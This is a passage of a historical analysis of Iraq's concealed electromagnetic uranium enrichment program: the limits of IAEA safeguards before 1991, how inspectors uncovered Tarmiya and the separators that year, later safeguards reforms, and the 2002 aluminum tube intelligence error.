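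## International inspectors at Tuwaitha, where the prototypes ran

IAEA inspectors never saw Tarmiya or Ash Sharqat before the air campaign, but they visited Tuwaitha twice a year. The prototype separators were enriching uranium there, in building 80, from the spring of 1988. Inspectors must have come five or six times between then and January 1991. They did not enter building 80, and had no right to under the rules for routine inspections.

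### What the inspectors came to check

Iraq's safeguards agreement followed a standard text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Its opening paragraphs cover all nuclear material in all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities. The procedures that follow are much narrower. Their objective is to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of material, and their main tool is bookkeeping. Inspectors compare a facility's records with what they can count and measure there:

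material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

A large positive result suggests that someone has taken material. But uranium that Iraq never entered in the books appears in none of these terms, so the operators in building 80 could use any amount of it without affecting the balance.

The agreement also limited inspectors on routine visits to the accounting records and to "strategic points" that the IAEA and the government had agreed on in advance. Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel fabrication laboratory and a storage facility. Thorne puts these areas at not much more than a quarter of the site. Inspectors normally gave one to seven days' notice and named the areas they would visit, and Iraqi officials could accompany them.

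*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written for the US Department of Energy, explains why the rules were so narrow. The governments that negotiated the standard text in 1970 and 1971 disagreed about how intrusive inspections should be, and they wanted a system they could afford. They concentrated on material already close to usable in a bomb and left out mining and ore processing. These choices made sense if diverting material from a declared civilian industry was the easiest way for a government to get what it needed for a bomb. They became harder to justify as enrichment grew cheaper and more accessible.

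In July 1991 Iraq admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that, according to Thorne, it had never reported. Some came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some from Iraq's own phosphate ore. Rosenthal and colleagues say Iraq had properly declared the ore concentrate from Niger and Portugal, which would make the undeclared total smaller. The two accounts agree about the Iraqi material, which matters more here. Iraq produced more than 100 tonnes of concentrate at Al Qaim and used it at Al Jesira, a plant near Mosul that made feed for the separators.

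Iraq did not have to tell the IAEA how much uranium concentrate Al Qaim produced, because the full reporting rules applied only once uranium was pure enough to enrich or to make into fuel. Iraq broke its safeguards agreement when it purified uranium for the separators without reporting it, but the inspectors had no record of the concentrate to check against Iraq's declarations.

### The unused right to go further

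The IAEA could look beyond the agreed points by requesting a special inspection, with access to additional places or records, if it judged that a government's information was not adequate for the agency to do its job. It first had to consult the government, whose consent it normally needed. If the matter was urgent, the Board of Governors, the IAEA's 35-member governing body, could call on the government to comply without delay. The Board could report a refusal to the UN Security Council.

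The agency never used this power in Iraq. Davis and Kay found no record that any member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had asked for a special inspection there or supplied data to justify one. The IAEA's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies, so they would probably have rejected such data. Rosenthal and colleagues add that officials had come to see special inspections as confrontational and thought the Director General would need a compelling case to request one. They suggest that the agency still tacitly relied on national intelligence services to discover any serious cheating and tell it where to look.

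Even with better cooperation, governments had little to offer the IAEA. They intercepted centrifuge orders in 1990, but the IAEA could not have worked out from those which building to visit. Rosenthal and colleagues say that at least one government suspected Tarmiya before the war. They cite a briefing about the site that someone gave the first postwar inspection team in May 1991, but the briefing doesn't show when the suspicion began. Davis and Kay date the suspicion to the war itself.

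The IAEA knew, even without intelligence, that it was seeing only a small part of Tuwaitha. In principle it could have called Iraq's information inadequate for that reason alone. But the same argument would have applied to research centers in many other countries, and governments had designed the rules to keep inspectors out of places with no declared material to check. To single out Iraq, the agency would have needed something more specific than the press speculation that Thorne mentions.

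### Whether the agency failed

Rosenthal and colleagues write that the safeguards system failed, since Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. Davis and Kay answer such criticism by pointing out that safeguards covered only declared nuclear material, not facilities. Kay had been the IAEA's director of evaluation, so he had some stake in that defense.

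The defense misstates the agency's legal mandate. The standard agreement of 1972 gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful use. In the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995), the Director General, Hans Blix, wrote that the agreement extended to material a state should have declared. He attributed the agency's limited ability to look for such material to "practical, rather than legal, considerations." Blix was seeking wider access and gained from a broad reading of his existing powers, but the agreement's text supports him.

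The defense is much stronger for individual inspectors. Someone visiting the reactors in 1989 could not simply have walked into building 80. The responsibility lay with the officials and governments who had let half of the mandate lapse. For example, the IAEA did not systematically study published information about countries' nuclear programs, although no rule prevented it. Studying it would probably not have revealed the separators, because intelligence agencies with far greater resources also missed them, but it might have given the agency grounds to ask Iraq questions.

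The agency's record on declared material was better, but not perfect. After the war, inspectors quickly located most of Iraq's safeguarded material, including irradiated HEU that the Iraqis had buried in farmland during the bombing. But Iraq had cheated at the inspected Soviet-built reactor. According to Davis and Kay, it secretly used a fuel bundle meant only for display to make about 3 grams of plutonium, and got another 3 grams from fuel elements that the IAEA had exempted from safeguards. A bomb needs several kilograms, so accounting designed to catch significant quantities would easily miss a few grams. Still, inspectors' limited access to undeclared buildings does not excuse missing a violation at a declared reactor.

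The crash program to make a weapon from safeguarded reactor fuel was a more dangerous test of the inspections, because its six-month schedule was about as long as the interval between them. If the engineers had kept to that schedule, inspectors might not have discovered that fuel was missing until the weapon was nearly finished.

The inspectors who uncovered the program worked under Security Council Resolution 687, which let them arrive without notice and gave them far more access than any safeguards agreement did. A speaker at the IAEA's 1992 General Conference nonetheless said that Iraq had shown how effective safeguards could be with the full support of member states.

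### The decisions of 1992 and 1993

Blix put his first proposals to the Board in November 1991. IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992) reports that in February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right to make special inspections, though it expected them to occur only "on rare occasions." Blix had also wanted the Board to explicitly endorse his plan to use information from governments, including intelligence. The Board's decision left this out, which annoyed Germany and Belgium.

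In 1993 Blix used this power to request a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in North Korea, partly because of American satellite images. The government refused, and refused again when the Board demanded access. The Board then reported North Korea to the Security Council. Inspectors never got into the two sites under this procedure, but the refusals turned a technical doubt into a public finding of non-compliance.

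A request to visit Tarmiya in 1990 could have had a similar effect. Iraq might have refused or tried to clear out the eight separators and their huge magnets, and either response would have drawn attention to the plant. But someone would first have had to name Tarmiya and persuade the Board, and Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the suspicion they describe would have been enough. Reaffirming the power would have helped even less at Tuwaitha, where nobody is known to have suspected building 80.

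Under the other decision of February 1992, governments were to report their plans for new nuclear facilities early and submit a completed questionnaire at least 180 days before construction started. Until then, a government normally had to provide design information 180 days before it brought in nuclear material. Tarmiya's first separator started on 23 February 1990, so Iraq should have declared the plant to the IAEA by late August 1989, when most of the construction was over. It did not have to declare Ash Sharqat at all, because that plant never received any uranium.

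This would not have exposed the prototypes or the plants, because Iraq had already ignored the later deadline and would surely have ignored an earlier one. The change would have helped only after someone had found a plant, by removing an excuse for not having declared it. Under the old rule, if a satellite analyst had identified Ash Sharqat in 1990, Iraq could have said truthfully that its declaration was not yet due.

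In early 1993 the IAEA's Board added a voluntary scheme for reporting exports of nuclear equipment and trade in nuclear material. The agency's staff had proposed in May 1992 that it include equipment for electromagnetic separation, but the Board adopted the Nuclear Suppliers Group's existing list, which did not yet have an entry for such equipment. The scheme also omitted uranium production, although France had told the Board that reports on uranium concentrate might have averted the events in Iraq. The scheme would therefore have missed both Iraq's separators and the uranium produced at Al Qaim.

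Later that year the IAEA began a broader review called Programme 93+2, named for its start in 1993 and its two-year deadline for proposals. It examined the cost, legality and technical value of possible reforms, and several countries tried them out. One was an "expanded declaration" describing a country's nuclear sites, research and plans. Preparing a first version took Canada's nuclear authorities two person-months and Finland's three person-weeks, so the work involved was a weak objection to asking for more information. The review separated measures the IAEA could adopt under existing agreements, such as environmental sampling at places inspectors could already enter, from those that needed new legal authority.

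### Environmental sampling

Inspectors take an environmental sample by wiping a surface to collect dust. A laboratory then measures the isotopes in individual particles with a mass spectrometer, which separates ions by mass, as Iraq's enrichment machines did on a larger scale. A particle with a much larger share of uranium-235 than natural uranium came from enriched material. The IAEA first used the technique in Iraq after the war; previously, only intelligence services had used it. In 1995, its Board accepted the technique for ordinary inspections.

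Wiping surfaces for uranium particles had the best chance of exposing the work at Tuwaitha of any measure that required no new access rights. Inspectors could have done it in the declared buildings without entering building 80. The uranium from the prototypes averaged 7.2% uranium-235. Workers washed enriched uranium off the collectors on site, so particles had many chances to spread on clothes, shoes and equipment.

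A positive result would not have been conclusive at once, because Tuwaitha also held declared enriched uranium, including the reactor fuel and the Italian stock at 2.6%. Measuring particles individually helps, because a mixture of the two materials might average 7% but its separate particles would not be near that level. Iraq would have had to explain any particles near 7%, and they could have given the IAEA the grounds it lacked for a special inspection.

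Inspectors had no access to Tarmiya, so sampling could not have led them directly to it, and the 1995 report drew no conclusion about whether sampling worked at longer distances. But Iraq sent Tarmiya's graphite collectors to Tuwaitha for processing, so samples taken at Tuwaitha in late 1990 might have contained particles from Tarmiya. The samples would not have revealed where the plant was.

Evidence from North Korea suggests that the technique works on a declared site. Inspectors there sampled boxes used for handling plutonium and found signs of several rounds of plutonium separation, but the government had admitted to only one.

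### What the Additional Protocol would have changed

The model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997, provided the new legal authority. Besides the reports on exports and manufacturing, it requires a government to describe every building on a nuclear site and gives inspectors access to all of them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, some inspections at declared facilities need only two hours' notice, while inspections at other locations the agency specifies need at least 24 hours.

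These rules would very probably have exposed the prototypes if Iraq had left them at Tuwaitha, because two hours' notice is too short to remove several large electromagnets from a building. But Iraq would more likely have moved the work before inspectors could see it. In 1987 it moved its gaseous diffusion group, which went on to develop centrifuges, from Tuwaitha to an undeclared site at Rashdiya. Albright attributes that move to rivalries inside the program, but it shows that Iraq could run enrichment research elsewhere. The protocol might therefore have delayed the prototypes and made them more expensive without revealing them.

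At Tarmiya, 24 hours' notice would have been short enough for inspectors to find the separators still in place, but the IAEA would first have needed a reason to ask about the site. The protocol does not entitle inspectors to search a country's factories at random.

Its rules on raw uranium might have provided that reason. Iraq would have had to declare Al Qaim and its output, and leaving the plant out would have been risky because American intelligence already knew that it extracted uranium. Iraq's declared research reactors ran on imported enriched fuel and had no obvious use for more than 100 tonnes of home-produced concentrate, so inspectors could have asked where it was going. That question would have been useful whichever enrichment method Iraq had chosen, because EMIS, centrifuges and diffusion all start with natural uranium.

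However, the protocol applies only to states that accept it. By March 2009, 90 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had concluded a protocol, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, but Iran, Egypt and several others with more than one nuclear facility had not. If the protocol had existed in the 1980s, Iraq could have declined it too, and inspectors would have kept visiting the same quarter of Tuwaitha.

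## How the program was found between January and July 1991

During the air campaign of January and February 1991, analysts identified Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. Davis and Kay report that early in the war an American aircraft, diverted from another mission, fired a few rockets into the plant's largest building. Reconnaissance pictures then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out.

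A few rockets do limited damage to a hall 120 meters long, and most factory managers would not send hundreds of workers into a building that might be hit again. Someone in authority evidently thought the contents were worth the risk. The building was therefore unlikely to be an ordinary factory, but centrifuges or missile parts could have justified the same effort, so the pictures did not show what the equipment was.

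Analysts also found identical buildings at Ash Sharqat, and large air raids hit both sites. Iraqi staff at Tarmiya later told inspectors that B-52 bombers had taken part. The planners didn't need to know what the plants were for as long as they knew the plants were important.

### The first inspection

UN Security Council Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April, required Iraq to declare its nuclear material and facilities and assigned the IAEA to inspect them. The agency set up an Action Team under Maurizio Zifferero, an IAEA deputy director general, with three other senior professionals and two clerks. According to Thorne, a team member, governments gave the team edited versions of their intelligence. Because of that intelligence, one of the team's first objectives was to trace a suspected centrifuge program.

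Thirty-four people from 20 countries carried out the first inspection in mid-May. At Tuwaitha, bombs had hit every important building dead center. The Iraqis had then stripped the wreckage, demolished more of it and scattered rubble from elsewhere over the site. In building 80, where the prototype separators had run, they had removed a thick reinforced concrete floor.

Iraq declared that staff in building 80 had studied plasmas and ion sources, made magnets and planned to operate a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. This account was close to the truth, because a separator consists largely of an ion source and a magnet. Two magnets still lay on a pile of debris. Nothing left in the ruins directly contradicted Iraq's account, although the IAEA noted in its report on the first two inspections that the building's electricity supply and cooling seemed too large for the declared work.

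The team visited Tarmiya on 20 May. Iraq had told the Yugoslav builders that the plant would make heavy military equipment, but it told the inspectors that the plant made electrical transformers, which could explain why there was so much electrical equipment. Thorne says the inspectors were struck by the huge electrical load and the many identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit a transformer factory. Machines that cut steel, wind coils and test finished transformers need different electrical supplies, so the identical cabinets suggested that the plant held many identical machines.

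According to Davis and Kay, the visit also ruled out a centrifuge or missile plant. Four of the five main buildings had clearly never held process equipment. The fifth, building 33, was harder to interpret, partly because the Iraqis had tampered with the site. The Federation of American Scientists reports that they had laid fresh concrete to hide where machinery had stood and painted walls to cover traces of uranium.

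When the first team left Iraq, it had good reasons to reject the wartime theories and Iraq's own explanation, but it had not established what the plant was for. Thorne and the IAEA report both say that EMIS was recognized later. Davis and Kay write that the power supply and layout of building 33 suggested EMIS, which could be read to mean that the team recognized the method while it was there, but the other two accounts don't support that reading.

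### The defector, the discs and the calutron veterans

While the first team was in Iraq, an Iraqi fled and told American officials about a huge EMIS project. Davis and Kay describe him as an electrical engineer who claimed to have worked on it. In early June, the Los Angeles Times' *Important Iraq Nuclear Facilities Survived, Defector Says* (1991) reported that a senior nuclear scientist had driven up to an American checkpoint in northern Iraq and asked for asylum. Both accounts probably describe the same person. The newspaper story covered facilities that had survived the bombing, not enrichment methods. Officials were unhappy that it had been published because they feared Iraq would put its remaining scientists under close surveillance.

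The defector's account needed checking because asylum seekers have a motive to make their information sound important. The New York Times later reported that the defector had disclosed a vast assembly of electromagnetic devices ready to start making bomb-grade uranium. That overstated Iraq's progress, since Tarmiya had only eight of its 90 separators and no second stage. But the defector had named a method, which analysts could now compare with what the inspectors had seen.

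Reconnaissance also showed Iraqis near Tuwaitha and Tarmiya repeatedly burying, digging up and moving large circular objects in May and early June. Analysts saw more than 20 of these objects on trucks, and another 50 to 80 trucks carrying boxed equipment under tarpaulins. Thorne says that Iraq dug up discs outside Tuwaitha immediately after the first inspection team left, while the Federation of American Scientists dates the important movements to just before that team inspected Tarmiya. Both could be right, because Davis and Kay describe repeated moves over several weeks.

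The discs were pole pieces from the separators' magnets. Centrifuges, missiles and transformers do not contain solid iron discs several meters across. A large cyclotron does, and Iraq had said it planned to run one at Tuwaitha. But a cyclotron normally needs only two such discs, so the number of discs was strong evidence that they were not for a cyclotron.

Experts who had worked on the wartime American calutrons helped interpret the new information by studying the first team's photographs of the buildings at Tarmiya. One of them was probably John Googin, a chemist at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge. According to a profile published by Y-12, in 1991 he helped review inspection data and photographs from Iraq and quickly identified places where Iraq was trying to build electromagnetic plants. The profile's claim that missiles then destroyed all of these sites cannot be right, because the raids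 on Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat came months before inspectors took any photographs. The profile is a tribute and may exaggerate his part in other ways, but his experience was certainly relevant.

Googin had joined Y-12 in 1944. His first assignment, according to Jasny's *John M. Googin*, was to recover the uranium-235 that ended up "everywhere except in the product stream." Tarmiya's chemical buildings were for the same work. A physicist looking at the photographs might have concentrated on the power supply, but Googin, who had washed uranium out of calutrons during the war, would also have understood why a plant full of electrical equipment needed so much chemistry.

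### The second inspection

The second team, 18 people from eight countries, arrived on 22 June knowing what to look for. Two days later it inspected Al Hamath, a site just outside the earth bank around Tuwaitha. An Iraqi officer said the two tall buildings there were for truck maintenance, but the Iraqis later called them a machine shop. Workers had emptied both buildings and removed parts of the concrete floor, although the bombing had not damaged either one.

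The Iraqis had left the overhead cranes, one of which was strongly magnetized. Steel can keep some magnetism after long exposure to a powerful field, so the crane was evidence that magnets had stood beneath it. It was also the same type as the cranes at Tarmiya. The inspectors concluded that Iraq had tested magnets at Al Hamath but had probably not enriched uranium there, because they found no suitable chemical facilities nearby.

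The team also went back to Tarmiya that day. Building 33 had none of the equipment a transformer factory needs to shape metal and wind coils. In another building, a rail 2 meters above the floor led to pressure washers big enough for a separator's vacuum chamber. Iraq said a third building was for recovering heavy metals, and the inspectors believed this. The answer undermined Iraq's cover story, because an EMIS plant needs such a building to recover uranium and a transformer factory has little use for one.

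The inspectors correctly concluded that Tarmiya was an EMIS plant, but they thought it had never operated and was still six to 18 months from starting, when eight separators had already been running. They calculated that five prototype separators at Tuwaitha, each making a gram of HEU a day for up to two years, could have produced at most 3 kilograms. Iraq declared a total of 7.3 grams of HEU from Tuwaitha. The surviving buildings and utilities were good evidence of Iraq's plans but not of its progress.

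### The convoy at Fallujah

The team still had to find the magnets. On 23 June it went to a military site at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad, where it photographed boxes through the fence but could not get in. From outside, the inspectors heard heavy equipment starting up and moving. Iraq let them in on 26 June, after the United Nations protested, but by then the site was empty.

An American satellite had observed the equipment being removed. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* (1992) describes cranes lifting dozens of discs out of the sand and onto tank transporters, which took them to another military camp. Within hours, Washington sent a coded message through Bahrain to Kay, who took over as the team's leader on 26 June. Kay later said that the agencies were "giving raw intelligence data to people who didn't have security clearances." This arrangement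 was new for the IAEA, and it made Iraq's accusations that the inspectors were spies more believable.

The team had given at least six hours' notice of each earlier visit, but on 28 June it arrived unannounced at a military transport compound at Fallujah. Guards again refused entry but let some inspectors climb a water tower just inside the fence. From the tower, the inspectors saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Other inspectors drove 30 kilometers around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed it. Iraqi security men fired at or over them and searched them, but the inspectors kept the film.

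The Iraqis had left in such a hurry that they had not fully covered many loads. According to the IAEA report, several inspectors saw and photographed coils, pole pieces and vacuum chambers. A disc by itself might have come from some other large magnet, but these three parts together make up most of a separator. When the inspectors asked to see the convoy, Iraq showed them a different one, assembled at Fallujah. They spent two days recording that it did not contain the equipment in the photographs.

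### Iraq's declaration

The Security Council sent senior officials to Baghdad, including Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general. In their United Nations report, they noted that three other weapons inspection teams had received satisfactory cooperation from Iraq and had no complaints about access. Iraq was therefore specifically obstructing the team that was looking for the magnets, which was further evidence of what it wanted to hide.

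On 5 July the UN Secretary-General told the Council that Saddam Hussein had promised full compliance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Again Vows U.N. Access to Nuclear Sites*. Two days later, as the third inspection began, Iraq declared that it had worked on electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment. It handed over a list of equipment and its locations, but still maintained that it had complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

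The first declaration was incomplete. On 11 July the chief inspector asked for a complete list of the facilities involved, in a letter that Al-Anbari (1991) forwarded to the Security Council. Three days later Iraq named the factories that had made equipment for the program.

The Iraqis had buried most of the separator parts at scattered places in the desert. They had tried to blow some of them up, but the iron of the magnets was too thick. The third team checked the declared equipment and sites. It also went to Ash Sharqat and confirmed that the plant there was meant to be a duplicate of Tarmiya.

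### Which evidence mattered most

The convoy photographs are the best-known part of the story, and the 1992 Los Angeles Times article called the discs the first solid proof of an Iraqi nuclear weapons program. The photographs mattered most in the Security Council, because they showed undeclared equipment and a government trying to remove it. They don't explain how the inspectors identified EMIS, because the team had recognized the purpose of Tarmiya four days earlier and had gone to Fallujah looking for magnets.

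The defector probably contributed most to identifying the method. Davis and Kay say only that the testimony made the puzzle "much easier" to piece together. The inspectors might have managed without it, since the power supply, the washing equipment and the discs all pointed to EMIS, and the veterans could recognize the combination. But someone first had to think of showing the photographs to people who had worked on calutrons. According to Thorne, the veterans evaluated the photographs while studying new information, including word of an EMIS program. If that word came from the defector, as seems likely, the veterans' review depended on the testimony too.

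Laboratory analysis provided independent confirmation. The first two inspections sent the IAEA's laboratories 83 samples of dust, soil, debris and other non-nuclear material. *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, describes uranium with extremely little uranium-235 as the most surprising result. Commercial enrichment plants normally discard uranium that still contains about 0.3% uranium-235. EMIS separates uranium-235 from uranium-238 much more completely in a single pass, so the uranium in the uranium-238 collector can contain far less uranium-235. One sample, from a collector that inspectors later recovered, contained only 0.06%, less than a tenth of the natural level.

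Laser enrichment was the only other method that could explain such a result, and nobody thought Iraq was ahead of Western laser developers. Even so, experts were slow to accept that Iraq had used EMIS.

The study also says that sample results helped force Iraq's admission after three inspections. This order is doubtful, because Iraq made its declaration on the day the third inspection began. In its report of 11 July, the IAEA was still waiting for analyses to prove that Iraq had separated isotopes. Some laboratories may have had earlier results, but the samples probably did more to confirm the declaration than to prompt it.

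### What outsiders could have learned before the war

Much of this evidence existed only because Iraq was trying to hide the program from people who were already looking. In 1990 Iraq was installing about one separator a month at Tarmiya. A satellite might have photographed a truck carrying a pole piece, but analysts would have had no reason to follow it. In June 1991 Iraq had to move dozens of pole pieces within days, while American satellites were watching the camps where it hid them. If Iraq had buried them far from any known site and left them there, reconnaissance might never have found them.

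The war also made it easier to defect, because before 1991 there was no American checkpoint in northern Iraq that a defector could drive to. Even then, an intelligence agency could have approached Iraqi engineers whom the program sent abroad to buy equipment or attend training. One engineer who knew the enrichment method could have revealed it years earlier, without any inspection. Recruiting an engineer would have been difficult, and the agency would have needed luck to choose one who knew about the separators.

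The veterans' knowledge was much easier to obtain. Googin was 68 in 1990 and still working at Y-12, a US government plant. Nobody could have shown him the inside of Tarmiya, but he could have described the combination of power supply, cooling and chemistry that an electromagnetic plant needs. Analysts could then have looked for that combination in satellite photographs, especially those taken during construction.

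That search might have failed, but it would have required only a few conversations and photographs that existing satellites could take. Ash Sharqat is evidence that comparing buildings could work. Once Tarmiya had attracted attention, analysts found Ash Sharqat, its twin, during the 42-day bombing campaign, before they knew what either plant was for.

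## The opposite error in 2002 over aluminum tubes

The discoveries of 1991 changed how American analysts interpreted a lack of evidence. In November 1990 they had judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program. By October 2002, when the agencies wrote a new National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), many analysts took missing evidence to mean that Iraq was hiding its program well. The estimate said that Iraq was rebuilding the program and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had ended the program in 1991.

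The presidential Robb-Silberman commission examined the failure in 2005. The Iraq chapter of its report, *Case Study*, traces the nuclear error mainly to the high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Iraq wanted them for short-range rockets, but most of the agencies thought they were for centrifuges.

### Waiting for Iraq to start again

The change took about a decade. In 1994 the agencies agreed that Iraq was determined to rebuild its program, would most likely choose centrifuges and would work hard to hide them, but had not yet begun. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that Iraq had started, and admitted that they could not tell whether it had. As late as December 2000 they saw no major steps toward rebuilding the program.

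This position was defensible. Iraq had concealed much of its centrifuge work until Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of its weapons industries, defected in 1995. UN inspectors left in 1998, which gave Iraq more opportunity to cheat. Expecting centrifuges was also more reasonable than it had been in the 1980s, because inspectors had since destroyed the electromagnetic equipment and Iraq had obtained German centrifuge designs. But the analysts now had a specific program in mind and were waiting for a sign of it. According to the National Intelligence Council, which oversees the NIEs, the analysts' fear of repeating the 1991 mistake grew during 2002.

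### The case for centrifuges

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq wanted 60,000 tubes of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminum alloy. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 inquiry, the tubes were to be 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters across, with walls 3.3 millimeters thick. Iraq also wanted them anodized (given a protective oxide coating), wrapped in wax paper and kept from touching each other in transit. UN rules banned Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose, because they could serve as centrifuge rotors. In June 2001 foreign authorities seized a shipment of about 2,000.

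The CIA had already told senior officials in April that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program." In its brief, the agency conceded that aluminum rotors would be a step backward from the steel ones Iraq had been ready to mass-produce in 1991, but pointed out that Iraq had successfully used outdated enrichment methods before, citing electromagnetic separation.

This applied the lesson of Tarmiya directly. But that lesson only removes an objection to the centrifuge theory and adds no evidence for it. If analysts use it freely, they can explain away any poor match between a purchase and its supposed purpose.

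CIA analysts later made the argument more carefully. They said that Iraq would build what it could, not what was best, and that old designs with aluminum rotors were the only ones it had built without much foreign help. They compared the tubes with two such designs, one by the American scientist Jesse Beams and one from the 1950s by Gernot Zippe. The Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear laboratories, replied that Beams had never got his design past the pilot stage. The match with Zippe's was poor too:

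| Tube | Inner diameter | Wall thickness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq sought in 2001 | 74.4 mm | 3.3 mm | 900 mm |
| Rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | 74.4 mm | 3.3 mm | 900 mm |
| Zippe's centrifuge rotors | Close to 74.4 mm in one design | Under 1 mm | Under 450 mm |

The CIA also had a contractor spin one of the tubes, which reached 60,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). The NIE reported this as a rough indication that the tubes were suitable and said that faster tests would follow. Stress in a spinning tube rises with the square of its speed, so the tube bore less than half the stress it would have borne at 90,000 rpm, the speed at issue in the later tests. Those tests, in January 2003, at first appeared to show that the tubes were too weak. The contractor then corrected the results, which satisfied the CIA but not the Energy Department.

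### The Energy Department's answer

The Energy Department published its first objections one day after the CIA's April brief. The tubes were half the diameter of the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990, and Iraq was not buying the other parts that so many machines would need. Iraqi agents were also asking for quotes in several countries and haggling over the price, which looked more like an ordinary military purchase than a secret one. The department could not yet name a use that fitted the tubes exactly.

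Four weeks later it could, because inspectors had found more than 66,000 similar tubes at an Iraqi factory in 1996, and Iraq had declared them as bodies for its 81 mm rocket, the Nasser 81. An eight-page paper that August confirmed that the alloy and dimensions matched. It also explained why the tubes would make poor rotors. Their walls were more than three times too thick, and several of the tolerances (the permitted deviations from the stated dimensions) were two to five times looser than a rotor needs.

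Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory supported this view. Iraq could have enriched uranium with rotors of this diameter, but would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make enough for one bomb a year. The IAEA estimated that Iraq's prewar design would have needed 1,600 to 2,000 machines for a similar output. Iraq wanted enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), the CIA took the size of the order to mean that Iraq planned an enormous centrifuge plant, while the Energy Department thought it was a reason to doubt the centrifuge theory, because no country seeking its first bomb had run so many machines.

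The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, also supported the CIA. It said the tubes' walls were too thick and their tolerances too tight for a rocket. This agreement made CIA analysts more confident. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket, which had the same thick walls, and had not seen the Energy Department's papers.

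The tight tolerances Iraq specified were the best remaining argument that the tubes were for centrifuges. Rocket engineers at the Defense Department agreed that Iraq had asked for more precision than it needed, but said the tubes would make "nice, straight-flying rockets" and thought inexperienced engineers might well over-specify. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* similarly explains that unskilled engineers would copy a foreign design as exactly as they could because they did not trust their own judgment. A centrifuge builder, by contrast, would have had to machine the tubes down before using them, wasting the precision Iraq was paying for.

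Iraq modeled its rocket on the Italian Medusa. A CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's exact specifications, but in early September 2002 the agency refused on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. One CIA analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he had twice tried to get information from the foreign government concerned and received nothing. Even if that is true, the agency could have checked the tubes against the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket, which the Energy Department had published a year earlier.

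### The dissents in the 2002 estimate

The Energy Department and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) both dissented from the NIE's judgment on the tubes. Only INR also rejected the larger conclusion. It thought Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons, but that the activities it had detected did not "add up to a compelling case" that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to get them.

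The Energy Department agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, based on attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the regrouping of nuclear staff, activity at suspect sites, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The commission called this position flawed because the evidence was so thin. The documents behind the main report about Africa turned out to be forgeries. The department's analyst denied any political pressure but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any agency's judgment, but that finding depends heavily on analysts' own accounts, and this remark is hard to reconcile with it.

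Many staff members at a planned magnet factory had worked on electromagnetic separation, but the NIE's passage on magnets says they had worked in Iraq's prewar centrifuge program. The agencies were still mistaking Tarmiya's specialists for centrifuge experts more than a decade after inspectors uncovered the site.

### Why Iraq wanted such precise tubes

The Iraq Survey Group later reconstructed where the specifications came from. Iraq's 81 mm rockets scattered badly, and in 2000 the head of its military industries, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, set up a committee to improve them. The committee limited variation in the mass of the rocket body to 30 grams either way, down from the 100 to 150 grams allowed in earlier drawings.

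The new tolerances follow from that decision. They let the outer diameter fall 0.1 millimeters below its nominal size, which removes about 31 grams of aluminum from a finished tube 868 millimeters long. They let the inner diameter exceed its nominal size by the same amount, which removes about 28 more. Together they allow the tube's mass to vary by just under 60 grams, almost exactly the range that a limit of plus or minus 30 grams permits.

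The coating and careful packing were also ordinary precautions, in this case against corrosion. Tubes that Iraq had bought from Germany in the 1980s had corroded after workers stacked them outdoors, touching each other, and Huwaysh had been angry when he saw them in 1998. One engineer also made the requirement for even wall thickness twice as strict as necessary because he feared being blamed for tubes that failed military inspection. Managers in his position could be imprisoned until they repaid the cost.

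Some facts fit the rocket explanation less well. Iraq had previously used tubes with looser tolerances, and in January 2003 its army approved Iraqi-made tubes that fell short of the new standard, while buyers were still seeking more precise ones abroad. The survey group attributes this to bureaucratic momentum and fear of Huwaysh. The officials it interviewed sometimes contradicted one another, and they had good reason to deny a nuclear purpose. But the paperwork also supports the explanation. The IAEA traced it before the invasion and found that each approved change in tolerances led to a matching change in what Iraq asked suppliers for.

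The survey group's findings also weaken the argument that Iraq would build whatever centrifuge it could. Mahdi al-Ubaydi, who had led the prewar centrifuge program, said he would have hesitated "a million times" before redesigning a centrifuge to a different size. Iraq already had 500 tons of the same alloy in shafts 120 millimeters across, and it could have tried to make larger and better rotors from them without importing anything. Analysts in 2002 may not have known about this stock.

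### How the reasoning of 1990 and 2002 compares

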